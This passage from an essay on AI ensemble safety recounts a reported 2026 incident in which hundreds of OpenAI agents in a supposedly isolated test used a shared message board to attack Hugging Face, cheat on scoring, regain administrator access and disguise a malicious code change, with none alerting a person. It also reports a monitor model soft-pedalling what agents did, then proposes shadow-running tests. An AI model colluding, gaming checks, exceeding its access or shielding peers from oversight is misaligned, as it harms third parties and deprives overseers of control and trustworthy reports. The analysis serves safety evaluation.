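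Lists of incidents show that failures happen, but not how often they happen per task, so nobody can use them to compare ensembles with single models. For example, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

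### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of harm by a large group of agents is the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in a supposedly isolated environment, without the safeguards used in its public products. The agents were meant to work separately, but they found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software service.

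According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Most of those that joined at the busiest time were trying to learn how the scoring worked so they could cheat.

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one OpenAI research model, and the rest were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Others had doubts but continued, including one that reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR scanned all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered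 alerting a person, but none did.

OpenAI says that the research model drove most of the attack and that its training had encouraged persistence and collaboration between agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company revoked the affected credentials, tightened its access controls and reported the attack to law enforcement.

Having many agents gave no protection because they weren't isolated from one another. OpenAI had already discovered agents misusing the shared service and had blocked some of their methods. The tests resumed on July 7, and the next day the agents found another way to communicate. Later in July, a different research model found material that earlier agents had left in the service and used it to regain administrator access.

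Tieman and Markou cite the incident as a warning that near-identical agents can fail together. The two accounts support that, but they can't separate the effect of using one model from the effects of impossible tasks and pressure from other agents. Nobody ran the same tests with models from several developers, so we don't know whether a diverse group would have behaved better. Other developers' models might have refused to join in, but METR notes that agents from other companies have also set up unauthorised message boards.

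Whether a dissenting agent can prevent harm also depends on the group's rules. In a majority vote, two careful members can overrule a reckless one, but on the message board, any agent could attack without permission. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1% chance of starting an attack. The chance of at least one attack is 1% if they all behave identically, but an attack is almost certain if they decide independently. Diversity can therefore make a catastrophe more likely when each agent can do serious damage alone.

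A veto did work once. An agent asked the others whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea.

The investigation had a similar problem of shared errors. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to some code. When METR asked another copy to check, that copy suggested the first might have overstated how serious the behavior was. METR saw no sign that the model was lying, but couldn't rule it out. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing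 credits in six days and still had to rely heavily on the model's judgment.

### A field test

An operator could use shadow running to compare an ensemble with a single model without adding risk for anyone. Both run in the background and receive the same cases at the same time, while the existing system continues to make the decisions. The operator records what each would have done.

The main baseline should be the best single model, chosen on earlier cases and given the same budget and time limit as the ensemble. The test should also include a team of copies of that model, to show whether any gain comes from using different models.

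Before the test starts, the operator should lock in the model versions, the rule for combining their answers, and a definition of severe error that includes omissions and harmful delays. Specialists should then rate the outputs without knowing which system produced them.

Specialists don't need to rate every case to compare two systems. When both systems would take the same action, any harm is the same, so the case doesn't affect the comparison. Suppose the ensemble and the single model handle 100,000 cases and choose different actions in 4,000 of them. Specialists rate those 4,000 and find 60 cases in which only the single model made a severe error and 35 in which only the ensemble did. If the systems were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.4% of the time. The ensemble therefore probably makes fewer severe errors than the single model, with an estimated difference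 of about 25 per 100,000 cases.

That does not show how many severe errors the two systems share. Specialists could estimate this by rating a random sample of the 96,000 cases on which the systems agreed. If they find no severe errors in 3,000 of those cases, the upper limit is still about 0.1%, or 96 of the 96,000. The test can therefore give good evidence that the ensemble is safer than the single model, even if it doesn't show that the ensemble is safe.

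Shadow running works less well for agents that take many steps. Once two systems choose different actions, they face different situations, and the operator sees only the results of the action taken. A realistic copy of the environment can extend the comparison, at least up to the first action that can't be undone. Resistance to attacks needs a separate test, in which people get equal time and resources to try to fool each system.

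Shadow running also can't show whether people trust the ensemble too much, because nobody acts on its advice. The next step would be to randomly assign each case to staff who see advice from either the ensemble or the single model. Measuring severe harm directly would require about 220,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 100 to 75 severe errors per 100,000 cases. A smaller study could use past cases with known mistakes and measure how often staff catch them, especially when every model gives the same wrong advice.

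When a developer updates one of the models, the operator can rerun the disputed cases with fewer new ratings, because specialists have already rated many of the possible actions. The operator would also need new cases, since the updated model may make severe errors where the old models agreed on a safe action.
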